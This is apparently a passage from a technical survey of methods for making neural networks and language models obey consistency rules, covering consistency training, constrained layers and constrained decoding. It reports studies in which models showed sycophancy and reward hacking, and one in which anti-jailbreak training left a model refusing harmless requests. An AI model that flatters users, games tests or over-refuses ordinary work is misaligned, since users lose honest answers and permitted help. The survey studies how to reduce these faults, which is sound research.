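Akyürek and colleagues also used the method to insert new facts, fixing a starting claim as true and training the model on it and its consequences. They tested whether the model could answer questions that depend on an inserted fact, and whether a model that learned "A is B" also knew that B is A. With trusted starting claims, gains ranged from 3% to 26% across these tests and the fact-checking test. As with LoCo-LMs, the rule works by supplying training examples, so the model may answer correctly about a consequence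 because an example stated it.

Their theorem about the version without labels depends on how accurate the model is at the start. If its starting answers are correct with probability at least p\*, seeing a correct related answer must multiply its chance of answering a new question correctly by at least 1/p\* on average. When p\* is 0.8, for example, a 50% chance has to rise to 62.5%. If the starting answers are mostly wrong, the chance has to more than double, which is impossible on questions the model already answers correctly at least half the time.

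### Copying a more consistent model

*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) trains smaller models on consistent answers from a stronger model, GPT-4. GPT-4 rewrites a question in four ways, answers each version, shortens the answers, and picks the best answer for each version from a list that includes the original correct answer. This is distillation, or training on another model's outputs, and it uses no rule penalty.

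The next table shows how often a classifier judged that Llama 3 8B's answers to paraphrases of the same held-out question entailed one another. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Fine-tuning | Without Chain of Guidance | With Chain of Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.216 | |
| LoRA | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| all weights | 0.501 | 0.531 |

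Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights accounts for most of the improvement. Training on question-answer pairs probably makes answers more uniform in style, which makes them easier to match. To check for this, Raj and colleagues had people label answers from a LoRA-tuned Llama 2 model. The share of paraphrase pairs with two correct answers rose from 32.6% to 34.7%, a real but small gain. They didn't report this check for the fully tuned models with the highest scores.

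On three other question collections, full fine-tuning still made answers clearly more consistent, while LoRA had little effect. With LoRA, the score on questions that call for long answers rose only from 0.084 to 0.140 at best, and on adversarially reworded questions it fell slightly, from 0.375 to 0.371 or 0.367. All of these tests used new questions but the same relation, paraphrase. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, dropped noticeably after fine-tuning.

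### Ignoring a user's opinion

Sycophantic models give in to a user's stated opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to resist such opinions. They first had the model answer questions without any hint. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested a random answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning and answer. The original answer is a fixed target, so training moves only the model's answer to the hinted question, whereas the two-way penalty above can move both answers. Half the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, to preserve the model's other abilities.

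This experiment is the clearest test of generalization to new relations. The model was trained on one kind of hint, then tested on new tasks and eight other influences on its answer. Most rows of the table show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of options show how often the model changed its answer. The control was trained on the model's own answers to prompts without hints.

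| Influence | Before | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| user suggests an answer (in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| a black square beside one option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| the order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| average of the eight new influences | 43 | 38 | 27 |

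The transfer to black squares is striking because a pattern of symbols has little in common with a user's opinion. The order of options is just as irrelevant to the answer, but training reduced its influence no more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore distracting text, and changing the order adds no text to ignore. If so, the model learned to ignore more than the training hint, but not every irrelevant change. The average reduction on new influences was 37% when the hints were worded in many ways, compared with 20% when only one wording was used.

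*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, BCT, with a true penalty called activation consistency training (ACT). Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. ACT gives the model being trained a prompt with a hint, and gives the original model the same prompt without the hint. It then penalizes the squared distance between the two models' activations at the final words the prompts share. Giving every prompt the same activations would not bring the penalty to zero, because the target comes from the original model.

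Both methods reduced sycophancy on new questions with the same kind of hint. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, resisted wrong suggestions 62.1% of the time before training, 73.3% after ACT and 74.0% after BCT. BCT moved the activations further apart, so a model can behave more consistently while ACT's penalty rises.

In separate runs, they trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. The percentages below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

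| | Before | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| complies with disguised harmful requests | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% is large, but part of it may come from a trivial solution. Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused in their plain form, so a model that refused everything would have been perfectly consistent. The last row shows that the model moved towards this. They expected that mixing in harmless requests would correct it, which again means keeping an ordinary loss. The test included both seen and unseen jailbreaks, so the overall figure doesn't measure how well resistance carried over to new ones.

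### When consistency reinforces a fault

These experiments began with models that usually behaved well on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead started with models they had trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user was right and the model agreed. These models then also agreed with users who were wrong. Other models learned to cheat on tests (reward hacking), to give harmful answers on many topics after training on bad financial advice (emergent misalignment), or to judge restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance.

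They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in more than 600 runs, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the methods fine-tune a model on its own answers, which in some cases it has also scored, revised or filtered for agreement. The other two are versions of ACT and BCT that compute a loss between paired prompts.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it, all methods | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
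| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| judging by "ambiance" | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The same training nearly always reduced cheating but usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani propose that the outcome depends on how stable a behavior is. Cheating takes a different form on each test, so answers that cheat tend to conflict and training for agreement weakens them, whereas agreeing with the user works the same way everywhere, so the training strengthens it. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, a comparison between two models measures stability within a single model only indirectly.

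Africa and Mani also examined methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They proved that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers have it more often, and less common if they have it less often. In most cases the scores had little to do with the faults, and training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as well as training on the selected one. They conclude that the main cause is the difference between the generated training answers and what the model normally writes. This explanation fits sycophancy less well. Training on an answer built by choosing the most likely word at each step lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, while choosing the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 and having the model revise its answer raised it by 7.8.

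Africa and Mani offer a plausible explanation for the conflict with the earlier sycophancy results. Their models' answers to plain prompts often contained the fault already, so BCT and ACT copied it. This can't fully explain the conflict, because the plain prompt in their example asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. The two prompts in each of their pairs also differ more than those in Irpan and colleagues' pairs, because the version with an opinion rewrites the entire question. This may make the plain prompt's activations a poor target.

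The increase was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. The danger for a typical chatbot may therefore be smaller than it appears from the table, although the faults were artificial and nobody knows how closely they resemble natural ones.

A developer can't use agreement alone to decide which of two conflicting answers to keep. To avoid training models to be consistently unsafe, Irpan and colleagues first removed the prompts on which the model already behaved badly, which required a separate standard of good behavior. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before consistency training, then retesting the model.

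## Enforcing the rule at use instead of teaching it

The methods described so far try to change what a model learns. A developer who mainly wants valid outputs can instead enforce the rule each time the model runs, which is called constrained inference. Some versions build the rule into a network's last layer, and others block invalid words as a language model generates text.

### Layers that allow only valid outputs

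Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced a network's last layer with one that does the following:

1. Compute the network's probability for every combination of outputs.
2. Set the probability of each combination that breaks the rule to zero.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The prediction is the most probable combination that remains. The table applies this to two photographs under the rule that sharks are fish. The network gives "shark" and "fish" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for photograph A, and 0.6 and 0.2 for photograph B.

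| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shark and fish | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| fish only | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| shark only (forbidden) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

Without the layer, the network would tag both photographs "shark" but not "fish". The layer gives A both tags and B neither. If B does show a shark, the output satisfies the rule only because the layer removed a correct "shark" tag, making the rule's condition false. Vacuous satisfaction is therefore a problem for hard enforcement too.

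For photograph A, the allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.37, so the semantic loss is −log 0.37. The penalty trains the network to raise this total, while the layer divides each allowed combination's probability by it, however small it is. Both methods compute the total with the same kind of circuit. Ahmed and colleagues' layer can also represent dependence between outputs, which ordinary semantic loss does not.

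MultiplexNet can enforce rules about numbers. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, first rewrite the rule as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative gets a formula that can produce only values that satisfy it. For the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2", the formulas are

x = g(r) + 2, or x = −g(−r) − 2

where r is the network's raw output and g(r) = log(1 + e^r), which is always positive. If r is 0.5, the formulas give 2.97 and −2.47, and both values obey the rule. The network also learns which alternative to use. The drawback is that the list can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their pathfinding rule would need trillions of alternatives.

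### What the guarantee covers

These layers apply the rule by calculation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. A tagger with such a layer obeys the shark rule on drawings and murky photographs, even if training included neither. None of the soft penalties in the earlier sections had such a guarantee.

But the guarantee is only that the outputs satisfy the rule as the developer wrote it. A tagger that fails to recognize a shark in murky water can still answer "neither". The guarantee also doesn't rule out reasoning shortcuts.

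*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* shows that enforcing a wrong rule can make predictions much worse. In one run on road scenes, the layer enforced a faulty formula from a small language model, and none of the layer's predictions obeyed the true rule. On a visual reasoning task, two formulas that allowed only 2% of the valid assignments reduced F1 from 0.81 to 0.45 and 0.54. Labels can partly override a penalty that is too strict, but a layer can never produce an answer its formula forbids. Formulas that were too loose did little harm with either the layer or semantic loss.

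Hoernle and colleagues raise a related safety concern, that a system with hard limits can't exceed them even in an unforeseen emergency where obeying them does more damage than breaking them.

### Soft and hard versions compared

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the two structured tasks that Xu and colleagues used for semantic loss, and added a third, in which a network must find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II. Each table cell gives the percentage of outputs that were valid, then the percentage that were entirely correct.

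| | No rule | Semantic loss | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid paths | 7.0 / 5.6 | 75.2 / 28.5 | 100 / 37.6 |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7 / 1.0 | 69.8 / 15.0 | 100 / 20.8 |
| Warcraft routes | 56.9 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 | 100 / 78.2 |

The layer did better on every task, although most of its grid paths and sushi rankings were valid but wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the layer could also represent dependence between outputs.

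*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) provides a cleaner test with a newer layer. The layer sets the outputs one at a time and works out which values the rule still allows for each. If the network's most probable value isn't allowed, the layer adjusts the probabilities just enough to put the most probable allowed value first. For example, if a shape must be yellow but the network gives yellow 0.3 and another color 0.5, the layer moves both to about 0.4, with yellow slightly ahead. *CASPER* tests the layer during training only, during use only, and during both.

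| Where the layer was active | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 map | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nowhere | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| use only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the rule when the network was used. When the layer was removed after training, the network was about as likely to draw invalid routes as one trained without it, so it had hardly learned the rule. Although every route on the larger map was valid with the layer in place, only 12.1% were the cheapest. The older exact layers that Konathala and colleagues tried, including the semantic probabilistic layer, exceeded the time limit on that map.

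Hoernle and colleagues compared MultiplexNet with a DL2 penalty on CIFAR-100. The rule required the network to give nearly all the probability to one group of related classes, such as trees.

| | Rule obeyed | Correct group | Correct class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no rule | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| DL2 | 85.8% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| MultiplexNet | 100% | 85.4% | 74.4% |

MultiplexNet's predictions always satisfied the rule, but it chose the wrong group for about 15% of the images. Because the rule requires confident predictions, the model made all of these errors with high confidence.

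*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* compares the layer with semantic loss, a penalty that hardly changed F1 except on tightly constrained tasks such as Sudoku. On Sudoku with the correct formula, the layer's F1 was 0.79 and the penalty's was 0.85. All of the layer's grids were valid, compared with 23% of the penalty's. The Sudoku F1 scores are too erratic to show which method fills in more cells correctly, because the layer's ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 across formulas logically equivalent to the correct one. On sushi rankings, the layer's F1 was 0.29 and the penalty's was 0.18.

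### Removing invalid tokens

Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding checks the rule before each one:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. A program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
3. The program sets the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescales the rest.
4. The model writes one of the remaining tokens, and the process repeats.

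Suppose a model is writing a program that begins "int x = 10; int r =", and gives the variable names x, y and z probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Only x has been declared, so its probability becomes 1.

Enforcing a rule at use can take little extra time. In *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a system for generating valid plans, constrained decoding took 20.6 milliseconds per token and ordinary decoding took 20.9. Preparing the rules for each task took a few seconds.

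However, checking one token at a time can distort the relative probabilities of valid answers. Suppose a model must name an animal and its class. It writes "shark" first 90% of the time, then follows it with "mammal" 99% of the time and "fish" only 1%. The other 10% of the time it writes "whale" first, then follows it with "mammal" 90% of the time. The valid answer "whale, mammal" therefore has a probability of 0.09, ten times the 0.009 of "shark, fish". But constrained decoding produces "shark, fish" 90% of the time, because it allows both first words and "fish" is then the only valid word after "shark".

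*AdapTrack* (2025) describes this problem and sets the better target of keeping the ratios between the probabilities of complete valid outputs unchanged. The semantic probabilistic layer does this by rescaling whole combinations. CASPER sets its outputs in sequence, so an early choice can force an unlikely later one, much as in the example.

Constrained decoding can also make answers worse if the rule is badly chosen. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that success is impossible under a constraint that excludes the correct answer and all the reasoning that leads to it, and guaranteed under one that allows only correct reasoning and answers. Most format rules fall between these extremes.

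### When enforcement improves predictions

Because many rules have exceptions, Wang and colleagues analyzed a softer form of enforcement. It multiplies the probability of each rule-breaking output by e^(−μ), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Setting μ to 0 changes nothing, and an infinite μ removes those outputs. They proved that some positive μ lowers the average cross-entropy if and only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true labels do.

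To see why, let v be the probability that the model's output breaks the rule on a given input. Enforcement changes the cross-entropy on that input by

μ × (1 if the true label breaks the rule, otherwise 0) + log(1 − v + v × e^(−μ))

At μ = 0, the slope of this expression's average is the true labels' violation rate minus the model's. Cross-entropy therefore falls as μ rises from zero only if the model's violation rate is higher. The expression is convex in μ, so if its average doesn't fall at first, the average never drops below zero.

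For example, suppose the model breaks a rule 10% of the time and the true labels break it 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues' formulas guarantee that cross-entropy falls by at least 0.048 at μ = 1.6 and doesn't rise for any μ up to about 5. An infinite μ would make the cross-entropy infinite, because true labels that break the rule would have a probability of zero. In a realistic case, the dictionary rule for semantic roles, the network trained without penalties broke the rule slightly more often than the human labels did, so mild enforcement might have helped a little.

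If the rule has no exceptions, strict enforcement can't increase the cross-entropy, and the average reduction equals the model's semantic loss. If photograph A shows a shark, its cross-entropy falls from −log 0.27 = 1.31 to −log 0.73 = 0.32, a reduction of 0.99.

A training penalty can reduce the benefit of enforcing the rule at use, because it reduces the violations that enforcement corrects. Suppose 2% of the true labels are exceptions and some available model never breaks the rule. With a penalty weight of 50 or more, the trained model breaks the rule at most 2% of the time, by the bound of u + 1/λ from the first section. Enforcing the rule afterwards then can't lower the cross-entropy.

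The conflict is sharper if the developer also enforces the rule during training. For a rule without exceptions, Wang and colleagues showed that training then minimizes

label loss − semantic loss

whereas a penalty *adds* the semantic loss. Training with enforcement does not discourage violations that the enforcement step will remove anyway, and some of them are useful. Take the traffic light whose red and green lights are never on together. Two independent outputs of 0.99 break this rule 98% of the time. But once enforcement removes "both on", the result is 49.75% "only red", 49.75% "only green" and 0.5% "both off". That is almost exactly the even split that independent outputs couldn't represent by themselves. A semantic loss penalty would push the network away from this solution.

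### The penalty inside the ordinary loss

Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, applies the same subtraction to language models. Suppose the variables x and y exist but z does not, and the next token in the training text is x. If the model gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the cross-entropy is −log 0.3 = 1.204. It has two parts:

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
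| avoiding invalid tokens | −log(0.3 + 0.3) | 0.511 |
| choosing among valid tokens | −log(0.3 / 0.6) | 0.693 |
| total | −log 0.3 | 1.204 |

The gradient splits in the same way. The validity part lowers z's score and raises x's and y's equally. The choice part raises x's score, lowers y's and does not change z's.

The 0.511 is the semantic loss of the rule "the next token is valid". Ordinary cross-entropy therefore already contains the penalty, with a weight of 1, on every labeled example whose label obeys the rule. Adding a penalty with weight λ only raises that weight:

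total loss = choice part + (1 + λ) × validity part

This helps explain why semantic loss made almost no difference on fully labeled MNIST. The extra weight can still matter when the ordinary loss leaves many violations, as it did on the grid paths.

If a program will remove invalid tokens anyway, the model doesn't need to learn to avoid them. Kim's constraint-aware training therefore trains the model only to choose among valid tokens. A smaller model may be enough for this. Suppose any two of five variable names may be valid, and the model gives the five names scores of 0, h, 2h, 3h and 4h, where h is the only number it can adjust. Some value of h gives any desired ratio between the probabilities of two valid names. Without the program, the model would also have to rank the valid names above the other three, and no value of h does this when the second and fourth names are the valid ones.

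Kim proved a general version of this. If any m names out of a pool of at least 2m + 1 can be valid, the model's final hidden state needs at least m − 1 numbers with constraint-aware training and 2m with ordinary training. Kim tested the theorem on small transformers with 12 valid names out of 61, for which the minimum widths are 11 and 24. With constraint-aware training, the excess loss (the loss above the lowest possible) fell from 0.01 at width 10 to 0.0004 at width 11. With ordinary training, it stayed above 0.8 at every width below 24. The ordinary model was first able to represent the answers at width 32, where its excess loss was still 0.18.

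These figures favor constraint-aware training because the ordinary model had to avoid invalid names without help. In a separate experiment on data needs, Kim compared the models after removing invalid names for both. The ordinary models' excess loss after 36 million training examples was still about 19 times that of the constraint-aware models after 2.4 million.

The experiments used small models and artificial code, so the savings for large language models are unknown. The method also makes the model dependent on the checking program. When x is the only valid name, the constraint-aware loss is zero even if the model gives x a probability of 0.1 and the invalid names a combined 0.9. Such a model would often write invalid code without the program.

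### Rules that a program can't check

Enforcing a rule requires a program that can check whether an output obeys it, and many rules about meaning can't be checked this way. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should use the facts that dogs have four legs and fish live in water. Nobody knows how to write these rules in terms of pixels, and the rule about dogs would be wrong for a photograph that cuts off the legs. It is also hard to check whether a model gives equivalent answers to paraphrases when the answers are long. A second model could judge whether the answers mean the same thing, but it would make mistakes, so the guarantee would be lost.

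A program that checks outputs also can't enforce a rule about how a network produces them. It can ensure that a car stops whenever the network outputs "red light", but not that the network gives this output only when it detects one. A training penalty can apply to the network's internal activations, as in activation consistency training, even if the developer doesn't know what those activations represent.

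Other rules apply across several conversations. Checking that a model's answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion takes two prompts, one with the opinion and one without, but a real user sends only one. The developer could run the other prompt as well, using about twice the compute, but would still have to decide which answer to keep if they differed. A solver such as ConCoRD can make a batch of answers consistent when all the questions are available together, but it can't revise answers the model has already given to other users.
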